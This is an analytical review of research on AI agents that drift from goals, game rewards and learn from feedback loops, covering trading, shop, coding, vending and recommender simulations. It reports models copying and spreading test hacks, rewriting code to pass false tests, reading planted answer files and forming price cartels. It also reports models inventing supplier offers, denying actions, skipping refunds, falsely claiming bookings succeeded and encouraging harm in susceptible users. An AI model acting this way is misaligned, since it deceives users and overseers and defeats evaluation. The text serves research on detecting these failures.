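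After the takeover under pressure, Qwen3 and Gemini without reasoning generally moved even further from the goal. Sonnet and Gemini with reasoning usually named the right goal but did not fully carry it out. In the takeovers with a temporary goal, most models put new money into profitable stocks but kept the clean stocks they already held, the same inaction the 2025 study found. Qwen3 did this even without a takeover. In one run it identified two holdings as prime candidates for sale, then kept them because it had no explicit order to sell. But its instructions already required it to use the whole budget, including earlier investments.

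Some apparent drift came from unclear wording. When the prompt did not mention existing investments, GPT-5-mini also failed to follow the goal fully after a takeover, and adding one sentence fixed this. A model's general tendency to put the system prompt above a user's message was a poor predictor of drift. Qwen3 showed this tendency more strongly than Gemini or Sonnet without reasoning, yet it drifted in more settings.

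In an emergency-room simulation, by contrast, most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. The agent orders a queue of patients and must put insured people ahead of uninsured ones, whatever their condition. Pressure comes from patient deaths, complaints and threatened news coverage. Drift is the number of wrongly ordered pairs divided by the number possible. Only Qwen3 still drifted noticeably in the pressure version, and only Qwen3 and Gemini without reasoning did in the goal-switching version. With their own histories, though, Gemini without reasoning and Sonnet with reasoning drifted under pressure, which neither had done as a trader.

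Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, and they also mention run length and the models' own values. Another possible reason is that up to four patients leave the queue at each step, so an inherited queue soon clears, while inherited stocks stay until the agent sells them. The samples are also small, with ten runs per model as a trader and five in the emergency room. The trading takeover under pressure started from a single GPT-4o-mini history.

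The latest models still have this problem. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) gave five leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, sessions in which a weaker model had cheated or written a false record. The leading models passed 81% of these takeovers, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. They often pointed out the cheating but left it in place. Because the tasks last only a few rounds, they show that models inherit bad conduct but not that it grows.

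Models can inherit good habits too. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small Qwen model's score on web-shopping tasks rose by about 35 percentage points when it inherited a larger model's history, while larger models generally did worse after inheriting the small model's. The effect shrank but remained when the researchers compared only runs whose earlier tasks had the same pattern of successes and failures. A history therefore serves as examples to copy as well as a record of results. Summarising the history at the handover raised the larger Qwen model's average success from 23.7% to 29.9% but cut the smaller one's from 28.6% to 14.7%.

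### Agents that slow down or stop

Agents can also drift without anyone pressuring them. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao et al., 2026) has agents run an online shop for 365 simulated days, using records of 98,843 real products from Alibaba's wholesale site 1688. The agent starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000-yuan deposit, can list up to 50 products, and gets a turn every 12 hours. It buys each item from a supplier only when a customer orders it, and it has to pay the supplier before it receives the customer's money. Refunds and bad reviews also arrive later, and they lower the shop's rating, which reduces demand for all its products.

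An order normally reaches its outcome within about 12 days. A year therefore allows roughly thirty cycles of this loop, which is plenty of time to learn from a bad product.

The study ran each of eight models three times in each of two agent frameworks, for a total of 48 runs. ReAct is a basic cycle of reasoning and tool calls, while Hermes adds planning, memory and code execution. In the selected results below, the last column shows the share of turns in which each operator used any tool during its least active 30 days.

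| Operator | Mean final assets (yuan) | Turns used in least active 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Three human participants | 217,610 | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 59,460 | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 52,930 | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 40,890 | 99% |
| Simple rule-based program | 24,480 | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, ReAct | 20,660 | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ReAct | 6,560 | 31% |

The best combination finished with 27.3% as much in assets as the human participants, who had never run an online shop. Six of the sixteen combinations did worse than the rule-based program, which just dropped slow or troubled products and replaced them using a daily market report.

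Several agents did less as their runs went on. With ReAct, Qwen3.7-Max used 68% of its turns in the first quarter of the year and 23% in the last, and it spent a growing share of its remaining effort checking on suppliers. In one Hermes run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that the shop could not recover, and did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 turns.

Others stayed active but did not learn from late feedback. In the runs the researchers examined closely, GPT-5.6 Sol traced bad outcomes to the product responsible and replaced it, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro left products unchanged after refunds. Claude Opus 4.8 cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322, on the assumption that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest. Demand for each product did not depend on the other products. As with the café's opening hours, the agent's own decision kept it from getting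 evidence that it was wrong.

However, low activity is not necessarily drift. Qwen3.7-Max earned the most with Hermes while leaving many turns unused, and a shop with 50 good products may need little attention. The gap between the agents and the human participants also reflects both drift and a lack of business skill. Separating the two would require a version in which refunds arrive immediately. If an agent still kept bad products in that version, it would have a problem with judgement that the delay doesn't explain.

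### Rewards and imitation

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn from a record of their own rewards while their weights stay fixed. It describes how an agent may abandon its trained behaviour because deviating keeps earning it rewards, and how a group may abandon it because members see others rewarded for deviating.

To test repeated reward, the researchers had agents solve maths problems either by writing code, which cost 0.7 units, or by reasoning alone, which cost 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. Each agent solved up to five easy problems, where writing code wasted money, and then faced a hard one. The researchers tested GPT-4.1-mini, the small model Qwen3-4B, and two versions of Qwen that they had trained to use code. They trained one version with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and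 worse answers, and the other with GRPO, which scores groups of answers and reinforces the best.

| Model | Code use on hard problems, after 0 → 5 easy ones | Accuracy on hard problems, after 0 → 5 easy ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |

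Code use fell substantially in the Qwen models. The paper also reports that the trained versions were less accurate than the untrained one, but the DPO version gave two fewer correct answers on the 157 hard problems.

Whether dropping the code was a mistake depends on what the agent expected to earn. Code costs an extra 0.5 units. At 5.0 units per correct answer, it is worth using if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points, but at 1.2 units it has to add about 42. For the untrained Qwen model, code use fell by 20 points and accuracy by between four and five, which suggests very roughly that each use of code raised the chance of success by 22 points. The sample prompt in the paper's appendix pairs a hard problem with a reward of only 1.2 units and instructs the agent to maximise reward, so an agent that took it literally had a good reason to skip the code.

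To test imitation, eight agents running on Qwen3-8B played a game for three rounds, each choosing whether to "collude". If enough of them did, the colluders' capital grew by 20%. If too few did, the colluders lost 20% and the others lost nothing. At first, with a threshold of four colluders, 76.8% of untrained agents colluded, compared with 57.1% of agents trained against collusion with DPO and 35.7% of those trained with GRPO. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 56 decisions, from eight agents in each of seven games.

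With a threshold of two or four, early success led more agents to collude. In one GRPO game, five of the eight agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. With a threshold of six or eight, early failures reduced collusion, often to almost nothing. The same feedback loop can therefore amplify or suppress a deviation, depending on the early results.

"Collusion" is too harsh a word for this behaviour. In the sample prompt, agents can invest in a shared pool, each agent's goal is to maximise its capital, and no victim is mentioned. An agent that sees five others invest successfully is right to join them. The experiment is good evidence that experience in context can override a trained preference, but weak evidence that agents learn misconduct from one another.

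In a third experiment, two sides bargained over a number, one to raise it and the other to lower it. Agents increasingly made proposals that did not favour their own side, especially when outnumbered. However, DPO-trained agents made few such proposals throughout all six rounds, which counts against the paper's broader claim that alignment training wears off quickly.

### Telling drift from its look-alikes

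Long-running agents often summarise old context to save space, and an agent may stop following an instruction because a summary left it out. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested a model on 20 project constraints from a long conversation. The model kept all 20 with the full text in view but only 46% after three rounds of summarising. It replaced the lost constraints with default choices and gave no sign of doubt. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) likewise found that a task can continue smoothly after a summary has dropped a user's side conditions.

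To check whether lost memory caused the drift, a tester can repeat the run with the goal restated at every step. If the behaviour recovers, lost memory was the likely cause. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) describes how a goal can remain in the context while the agent loses track of which object it applies to, so the tester should restate both. Lost memory cannot explain most of the inherited drift in the trading simulation, where many models named the correct goal while failing to pursue it. Both MerchantBench frameworks compressed old history, so lost memory might explain why Qwen3.7-Max decided on day 282 of one run that the year would end on day 285.

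Simply shortening the agent's history is a poor control. Sinha and colleagues found that models kept accurate running totals for longer when they saw only their most recent turns, because they no longer saw their old mistakes. But in a task with standing instructions, the same cut could also remove the goal. A tester has to remove the agent's past conduct and keep its instructions.

A run without pressure helps distinguish drift from capability limits. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents twelve tasks and one rule, such as to write passwords directly into the code for easier testing. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke this rule increasingly often even when the code contained no arguments against it. A separate check did not confirm that the violations were deliberate, so the agents were probably failing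 to follow the rule rather than choosing to break it. Wu and colleagues used a stricter filter, scoring each model only on tasks it could solve alone.

Takeovers need one more control, because the new model inherits the first model's situation as well as its history. A trader who is given the wrong stocks has to sell them, which is more work than never having bought them. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) controls for this in coding tasks by keeping the files the first model changed but deleting the record of how it changed them. The trading simulation could do the same by giving the new model GPT-4o-mini's portfolio without its messages. If the new model then sold the wrong stocks, that would suggest it had kept them before because it was copying the history, whereas if it still kept them, the problem would be that it is bad at selling.

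The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that the agent changed its plan for a good reason. Saebo and colleagues also told GPT-5 mini to skip a repeated security check to save time, while comments in the code argued for the check. By the ninth task, it was doing the check anyway in every run. When they reversed the instruction and the comments, it drifted far less. The difference shows that the model favours security, but an engineer who kept reading such warnings might also refuse to skip the check. A tester could show all the warnings at once to a fresh agent on its first task. If that agent also does the check, the warnings were the cause. If only an agent that has completed eight tasks does so, its own history is the more likely cause.

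## How do simulations show reward hacking that grows with feedback?

In the trading simulation, drift showed up as money in the wrong stocks. Reward hacking is harder to spot because it raises the score, so a tester who records only the score will mistake it for progress. After every round, the tester needs to know both the proxy score r̃ and r\*, the true value of what the agent did.

People rely on proxies because r\* is hard to determine in ordinary use. It is easier in a simulation, where the builder can keep a second, stricter check that the agent never sees, or plant a shortcut and record whether the agent takes it.

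### Planting the shortcut

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* plants shortcuts in text games such as Wordle and Tower of Hanoi. The agent gets a mock file system alongside each game. Some files are irrelevant, while others contain the answer, or game code with a bug that lets a player break the rules. In two-player games, planted files reveal the opponent's instructions or let the agent add to what the opponent reads. A function h(o, a) equals 1 if action a, taken after observation o, uses a planted exploit, and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to judge a transcript. The function misses any exploit the builders did not plant, and it can flag an agent that opened a file out of curiosity.

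The main experiments used five models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6 Plus and GPT-5-Codex. The researchers made Wordle harder by cutting the allowed guesses from six to two, and Tower of Hanoi harder by adding disks. Hacking rose with difficulty for most models and games. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found the same pattern in data and programming tasks. The harder versions took more work to solve honestly but offered the same shortcuts. Exploit rates rose in all 13 models, from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. This complicates any test over many rounds, because an agent whose early mistakes leave it with a harder problem may hack more later without having learned anything from feedback.

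All five models hacked less when told to follow the rules, and even less when told not to exploit bugs or shortcuts, but some hacking remained. The ordinary prompt gave the agent access to the files and did not forbid reading them, so some of the improvement probably came from clearing up an ambiguity. Hacking that continued despite an explicit ban is better evidence of a problem than hacking under the ordinary prompt. Threatening to replace the models if they lost made little difference, and Claude and Gemini hacked less under that pressure.

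The ten-game Wordle runs, 20 for each of the three models that cheated, come closest to testing a feedback loop. The models almost always cheated again after a first hack, but this could happen without one hack causing the next. For example, if half the runs cheated in 90% of games and the other half never cheated, the chance of cheating after an earlier hack would be 90%, compared with 45% overall, even though no game affected any other. The timing of the first hack is stronger evidence, because a run with a constant 90% rate would nearly always cheat in the first game, and the models often started later.

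A separate experiment fits the idea that models just remember where the answer is. Qwen and Kimi, which never cheated in the ten-game runs, read the answer file in every run when the prompt told them where it was, and in no run when they had to find it. Wiping the memory between games would show whether memory mattered at all, but the study did not include such runs. Moving the file before each game would help show whether an agent had learned to search for answers or only remembered a path.

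### Defending a correct program

In those games the agent has to find a shortcut, whereas Chen and colleagues studied feedback that is itself misleading. In each of 184 programming problems with four public tests, they swapped the expected outputs of two tests, so the input-output pairs (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) became (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁). No correct program can pass the swapped tests. The model wrote a program, saw one failing public test, and could revise its work up to eight times. At every turn, hidden tests with correct expected outputs measured whether the program actually worked.

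A correct program fails only the two swapped tests, so all the feedback is false as long as the program stays correct, and the model has to keep rejecting it. Once the model changes the program to fit the false feedback, the program may also fail a sound test, and the next message may be true.

The table shows the percentage of programs that were correct. COBALT is the researchers' method of using saved attempts to train small models to repair code.

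| Model and tests | First program | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, two tests swapped | 82.4 | 71.4 | 79.7 | 73.4 | 78.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, two tests swapped | 68.9 | 60.5 | 59.7 | 55.3 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B with COBALT, two tests swapped | 47.0 | 41.5 | 43.8 | 42.2 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3 8B with COBALT, sound tests | 46.6 | 51.7 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 56.9 |

GPT-5 lost 11 points after the first message and then fluctuated. Claude's decline is clearer evidence that reward hacking grows with feedback, because it continued for most of the run. The Qwen rows show that repeated revision did not cause the decline, since the same model gained ten points when the tests were sound. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the sound tests covered 250 problems and the swapped tests covered a subset of those, but the starting rates were nearly equal.

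GPT-5, used as a judge, classified the changes and found that models had most often started solving a different problem from the one they were given. Cruder changes accounted for a minority of the damage. In one example, a model that had already rewritten its prime-number checker to reject 2 added a special rule to accept 0. Each change satisfied a false test, and the first remained in place after the second was added.

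COBALT training increased the number of turns in which Qwen engaged in reward hacking from 229 to 855. Adding examples of false feedback to the training reduced that number to 85. With those examples, accuracy under the swapped tests rose from 47.7% to 50.5% over the eight turns.

This differs from tampering, in which an agent edits the tests or the program that scores them. Tampering can succeed in a single step, and a tester can prevent it by locking the files. Chen and colleagues' models could change only their own code, and locking a file doesn't help when the test inside it is wrong. The model has to trust its understanding of the task over the test result. The models made changes that passed more of the visible tests and broke the program. This counts as reward hacking even though nobody warned them about bad tests, because the definition doesn't require intent.

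### Hacks that pass between coding agents

Feedback can also spread a hack from one agent to another. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) uses two graders to track this. The leaky grader runs the submitted files together with the tests, so a submission can interfere with its own result. The strict grader runs the solution in isolation and compares its answers with the correct ones. A submission counts as a confirmed hack only if it contains a known trick, passes the leaky grader and fails the strict one.

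The researchers trained small open models against the leaky grader until they hacked, then used two of them as sources of example programs. Fourteen other models attempted 163 new problems after seeing programs that one of the sources had written for other problems, with a note that those programs had passed the grader. Capability alone didn't predict which models copied the hacks. With ten examples from the source built on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, confirmed hacks made up 84.9% of submissions from Claude Opus 4.7, 76.5% from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 17.4% from Claude Opus 5 and 0.4% from GPT-5.5. Most of the open models stayed near zero.

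To see whether hacks could outlive their source, Hu and colleagues built chains in which each agent saw only passing programs from the agent before it. Let x be the share of those programs that are hacks, and suppose it is small. An agent that sees k examples then has a chance of about kx of seeing a hack. If it copies a hack it has seen with probability θ₁, about kθ₁x of its attempts are hacks. Only passing programs move on, and a share u₀ of attempts pass when there are no hacks to copy. The next agent's share of hacks is therefore about

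x(t+1) ≈ R·x(t), where R = kθ₁/u₀.

R plays the same role as g in the earlier equation. Hacks spread from a small start when R is above 1 and die out when it is below 1. With k = 5 and θ₁ = 0.1, R is 0.56 if agents pass 90% of the time but 1.67 if they pass 30%. Hacks spread more easily on hard problems because fewer honest programs dilute them.

The results from the chains were broadly consistent with this. Across all 163 problems, honest programs generally diluted the hacks. On problems that a model solved in no more than half its attempts, hacks survived in several chains and multiplied in Gemini 3.1 Pro's. For that model, R was about 3.4 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.3) when the hacked examples included comments justifying the hack, and below 1 when they didn't. The justifications also became more common and more persuasive along the chain, so the agents were not just copying the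 original hack.

In the most convincing experiment, the researchers changed the feedback loop by adding honest programs to the candidates that one agent could pass to the next. They had calculated that hacks would stop spreading once the additions made up about 53% of the pool. Hacks multiplied with no additions, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. This is good evidence that the exchange between agents sustained the hacking, although it comes from one model and three chains per setting.

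Hacking can also affect which agents get work. After seeing each agent's pass record, several coordinating models chose the hacking agent more often than an otherwise similar one that didn't hack. In a team that shares its code, this would expose the other agents to more hacked examples.

### Agents that improve against a judge

In a self-improving agent, the feedback loop changes the agent's own prompt. One model rewrites the prompt, a judge model scores the results, and the system keeps the best-scoring version. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running such loops on contract review, legal compliance and code quality.

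In one loop, the optimiser began every explanation with stock terms that the judge rewarded. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding faulty clauses. The size of the increase is uncertain. Both percentages can come from the same set only if it has at least 65 cases, and no compliance suite has more than 19, so the figures either pool several suites or cover different cases.

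In another evaluation, agents found files left over from earlier evaluations, including the expected answers, and copied them. The output of earlier runs had become the input of later ones. The agents passed all 47 cases in a contract suite, compared with 68.1% in a clean workspace. They also reproduced a mistake in one case's answer key that no honest reader would make, which revealed the copying. Wahi now deliberately includes cases with such mistakes in their answer keys and treats a perfect score as a reason to investigate.

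Selection by score can produce a hack without any agent looking for one. In one case, an optimiser replaced a judge's scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, so the software silently entered 3 out of 5 for every rating. A constant 3 was closer to the reference scores than the judge's earlier ratings, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the placeholder.

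Bad data can steer these loops, just as false tests steered the coding models. When faulty labels marked correct warnings about missing tax clauses as mistakes, the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt. Wahi's account is one engineer's report, based on single runs and suites of 9 to 100 cases. It shows that these failures happen in working systems, but not how often they happen.

### Misconduct in Vending-Bench

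Unlike a coding problem, a simulated business has no right answer to check against. Vending-Bench scores an agent on how much money it has, and much of the interesting behaviour is in how the agent makes that money.

Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel with competing agents and raised the price of bottled water to $3. It then wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. According to Claude World, the model got a 40% discount by falsely telling a supplier that it bought from nobody else. In its year-end review, it listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies.

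Newer models have not steadily improved. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports fewer price cartels than with earlier models and no deception that the company could find. The company's later *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a return to the old tactics. Fable 5 told a supplier about a cheaper competing offer that didn't exist. It also planned to become a rival's stock supplier, which its reasoning described as "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

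Claude Opus 5 also invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements. Vending Times reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. It isn't clear how much the models earned from this behavior. Press reports credit Opus 5 with $11,182 in the competition, but the leaderboard lists that figure as its average when running alone.

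Nobody told the agents to lie or fix prices. Whether their behavior counts as reward hacking depends on the definition. Thaman limits the term to exploits of the reward or the way it is measured. These cases don't fit that definition, because the money was real within the simulation and the balance was accurate. If reward hacking means raising a proxy in ways that defeat its purpose, unpaid refunds come close, because they raise the balance but lose goodwill, which the score doesn't count.

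The cartel looks more like the ordinary pursuit of a badly specified goal. It made the money the owner had asked for, at customers' expense. Invented offers are similar, and many human buyers bluff in the same way. The exact instructions matter because an agent told to maximize profits "At All Costs" would have some excuse for taking those words literally. That phrase appears in the full headline of *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, but Andon Labs summarises the goal as "maximize money balance over time".

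Adding a rule that requires honesty and fair refunds would help distinguish between the explanations. If the misconduct stopped, the problem was an incomplete goal, which better instructions would fix. If it continued, as some hacking did after the explicit ban in the text games, the owner would need a different model or close supervision.

### Showing that feedback caused the rise

The Vending-Bench reports show misconduct, but they do not show that it grew because it succeeded. To test this, Andon Labs could run two versions of the simulation, one in which suppliers lower their prices in response to invented offers and one in which they ignore them, and count the invented offers each month. If these became more common only in the version where they lowered prices, feedback would be the likely cause.

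A rise in reward hacking over many rounds doesn't establish that feedback caused it, because longer runs differ in other ways. Thaman found that exploit rates jumped when tasks reached five linked steps. The fifth step was also the first that agents couldn't check for themselves, so the jump can be explained without feedback.

More rounds also mean more chances to hack. Hu and colleagues had a hacking model write plans for clean coding models. One of the coding models, Llama 3.3 70B, produced a hack on 16.0% of problems with one attempt, 22.3% when it could revise after seeing the grader's output, and 40.9% when the planner could revise too. With a clean planner, it produced no hacks in any of the three setups, so feedback alone was not enough to cause hacking. But a problem counted as hacked if any attempt was a hack. At 16% per attempt, three independent attempts would give 41% without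 any feedback.

Extra attempts alone can't explain the increase in hacking. After seeing ten examples from the Qwen source, GPT-5.5 hacked in 0.4% of first submissions, but in 24.9% of the cases where its first program failed and it received feedback. Eight independent attempts, each with a 0.4% chance of hacking, would produce a hack only about 3% of the time. However, the 24.9% figure excludes problems GPT-5.5 solved on the first try, so problem difficulty may account for part of the gap.

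A cleaner experiment would give every agent the same problems and number of attempts, and vary only what the agent sees after each attempt.

| What the agent sees after each attempt | What a rise in hacking would suggest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Extra attempts are enough |
| "Failed", without details | Pressure to change something is enough |
| A shuffled result, taken from another problem | Any detailed message is enough |
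| Its own result | The content matters, if the rise is larger than in the other versions |

In the shuffled version, results come from the wrong problem, and the swapped tests showed how much harm such false feedback can do. The tester would therefore learn little from a drop in accuracy and should instead compare confirmed hacks, using something like the leaky and strict graders.

Plotting the proxy and the true outcome by round shows the difference. If both rise, the agent is improving. If the proxy rises while the true outcome stays flat or falls, the agent is probably hacking. If both fall, the cause is more likely confusion or drift. For the swapped-test experiment, the two lines would be the shares of public and hidden tests passed.

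Averaging across runs can mislead. If each run switches suddenly from honest play to cheating, but at a different time, the average will show a gradual rise that no single run had. Lining the runs up at their first hack avoids this. If runs stop once the agent passes, the later rounds contain only the problems it found hardest, so the average may show hacking increasing just because the easy problems have gone. Testers can prevent this by keeping finished runs in the average at their last value.

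## How are loops through users, markets and retraining simulated?

A coding agent can get through eight rounds of feedback in minutes, but one round may take weeks when the feedback passes through customers or the data that trains the next model. The damage is also harder to see, because the feedback changes a population or a dataset, and no single transcript contains the error. A company can't rerun the same period with a different model to find out which customers would have stayed. Simulations compress months of feedback into a few steps and use a rule in place of people's behavior.

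### Performative prediction

The basic theory comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that charges risky-looking applicants more interest makes them more likely to default.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once that model is in use. Each round of retraining then finds the best model for the data that the previous model produced:

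θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θ(t)).

Whether this process settles depends on three numbers:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how much the data can move when the model changes. The distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. The distance between distributions is the least work it takes to reshape one into the other, like moving earth between piles.
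- β, the smoothness, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change.
- γ, the strong convexity, is the least curvature the loss can have. If the loss is a steep-sided bowl, its lowest point barely moves when the data shift a little.

One round of retraining multiplies the gap between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable model, which is the best model for the data it produces. The ratio corresponds to g in the earlier equation, except that it is an upper limit.

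Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same formula fits a bank with two groups of applicants. Suppose that 70% of group A and 30% of group B would default if predictions had no effect. Suppose also that each prediction, through its effect on interest rates, adds a quarter of (prediction − 50%) to the group's default rate, so ε = 0.25. With squared error as the loss, β and γ both equal 2, so εβ/γ is 0.25.

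| Times retrained | Predicted default rate, group A | Actual default rate, group A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.00% | 75.00% |
| 1 | 75.00% | 76.25% |
| 2 | 76.25% | 76.56% |
| 3 | 76.56% | 76.64% |
| Limit | 76.67% | 76.67% |

The remaining gap shrinks by a factor of four each time, as the theory predicts. But a loop that settles can still do harm. The final predictions match the outcomes exactly, so an auditor would find nothing wrong, even though the bank's predictions have raised group A's default rate by almost seven percentage points.

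The stable model doesn't have the lowest error. A model that predicted 90% for group A and 10% for group B would produce actual rates of 80% and 20%. Its predictions would be too extreme, but its mean squared error would be 0.170, compared with 0.179 for the stable model, because it would push people towards outcomes that are easier to predict. If low error is the proxy objective, reducing it this way is reward hacking.

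Retraining can fail to settle when outcomes respond abruptly to the model's predictions. In another example from the paper, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than ½, and 0 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A route planner would behave this way if it predicted that a road was clear, sent everyone there, was retrained on data from the resulting jam, and then sent everyone elsewhere.

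A language-model agent may meet none of these conditions. Many different settings of its weights can do equally well, so its loss is not shaped like a single bowl and has no positive γ. A small change in weights can turn an agent that refuses refunds into one that grants them, and customers will react, so ε may be very large. The theory also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data, but customers remember what happened last time. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions on ε, β and γ fails. It may still converge, so the theory can neither guarantee nor predict the outcome for a language-model agent, and finding out requires running the loop.

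### Recommenders that train on their own recommendations

*EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) simulated a retraining loop for recommender systems that contain a language model. A recommender is simpler than an agent, but its outputs also shape the data it later learns from. The researchers used records of films (MovieLens-1M), books (Amazon) and local businesses (Yelp). They trained each system on the earlier part of a record and divided the rest into five periods. In each period, the system recommended as many items to each active user as that person had actually consumed. The simulation then counted every recommendation as consumed, added it to the data and retrained the system.

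In one of the three designs tested, GPT-4o generates made-up interactions with items that nobody has tried yet. In another, it writes profiles of users and items. In the third, the small open model OPT-6.7B produces the recommendations itself.

Both GPT-4o designs favoured popular items more than the real users had on all three datasets, and the gap kept growing over the five periods. Other errors were large but grew little. The profile writer got the occupation wrong for 93% of MovieLens users, often choosing "film critic", which isn't an occupation in the dataset, and the rate stayed above 93% in later periods. In the earlier equation, this occupation error looks like a large b and a small g.

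On the film data, the OPT design's internal representations of users split into two groups. The distance between the groups' centres rose from 3.73 to 9.29, even though the groups had nearly identical tastes in genre. LightGCN, a conventional recommender, showed little or no such separation.

There is some reason for caution because Park and colleagues grouped users by where they ended up in the last period and then traced the groups backwards, which makes the separation more likely to look greatest at the end. Applying the same procedure to LightGCN only partly addresses this problem.

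They also suggest that the system's earlier recommendations were shaping its later ones. For 86–92% of users, the model paid most attention to an item in their history that the system had recommended during the simulation. When real choices replaced half of the added items, the figure dropped to 45–65%. But a model that simply attended to whatever filled the history would show much the same drop.

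### Models that train on their own text

*Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that learns from its own answers while its users change. The loop is self-consuming because each generation of the model learns from text the previous one wrote, and performative because people whom the model serves badly stop using it, so it receives fewer prompts from them.

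In the news task, the model continues newspaper articles, and each of three new generations trains on 5,000 continuations by the previous one. Left-leaning articles, the disadvantaged group, fall from 40% to 22% of the prompts. A classifier then labels the model's continuations of 1,000 politically balanced articles, so a right-leaning share of 50% would be neutral.

With Llama 3.1 8B, the right-leaning share rose from 55.9% to 71.4% when each generation continued training from the previous one. When human-written text with the same change in the mix of articles replaced the model's own text, the share reached only 59.8%. It reached 64.9% when each generation restarted from the original base model. Keeping all the earlier data in the training set slowed the rise but did not reverse it.

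In a maths task, by contrast, one kind of bias shrank. Over five generations, easy school problems gradually displaced olympiad problems, and the gap in accuracy between the two narrowed. Overall accuracy also fell, so the smaller gap was not an improvement.

The simulation's weak point is that the model's output affected retraining but not whether users left. The disadvantaged group's share fell on a fixed schedule whatever the model wrote, so a perfectly fair model would have lost the same people. However, a comparison using Llama 2 7B suggests that the departures mattered little.

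| Prompts used in the news task | Right-leaning share at the start | After three generations |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompts reused, 40% disadvantaged | 58.0% | 70.6% |
| New prompts, falling from 40% to 22% | 58.0% | 74.0% |
| New prompts, held at 40% | 58.0% | 74.6% |

Bias rose at least as much when nobody left. The training method made more difference than whether anyone left. When Wang and colleagues used DPO to favour the better-written of two answers, the right-leaning share in the performative loop fell slightly, from 63.1% to 61.3%.

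### Learning to manipulate the users who allow it

Users can also supply the reward directly by rating answers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Another copy of the same model usually played the users. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot on the ratings, then collected new conversations with the updated version.

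In one setting, the chatbot tries to book a ticket and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tend to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentions the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users describe a temptation such as drug use, and some give good ratings to a chatbot that encourages them to give in. The chatbot learned to do so within a few rounds of training.

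The researchers then made only 2% of users susceptible in this way. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A tester who averaged over all users would see almost no harmful behaviour. Public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

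Adding standard safety examples barely helped in the temptation setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the data stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot began discouraging users from booking at all.

This is good evidence that a model trained on ratings can learn to identify a small group of susceptible users if the conversation shows who they are. It isn't evidence of how many real people would reward such behaviour, because the researchers built the susceptibility into the simulation. They acknowledge that one of the four settings, in which users have a good experience after taking harmful advice, is unrealistic.

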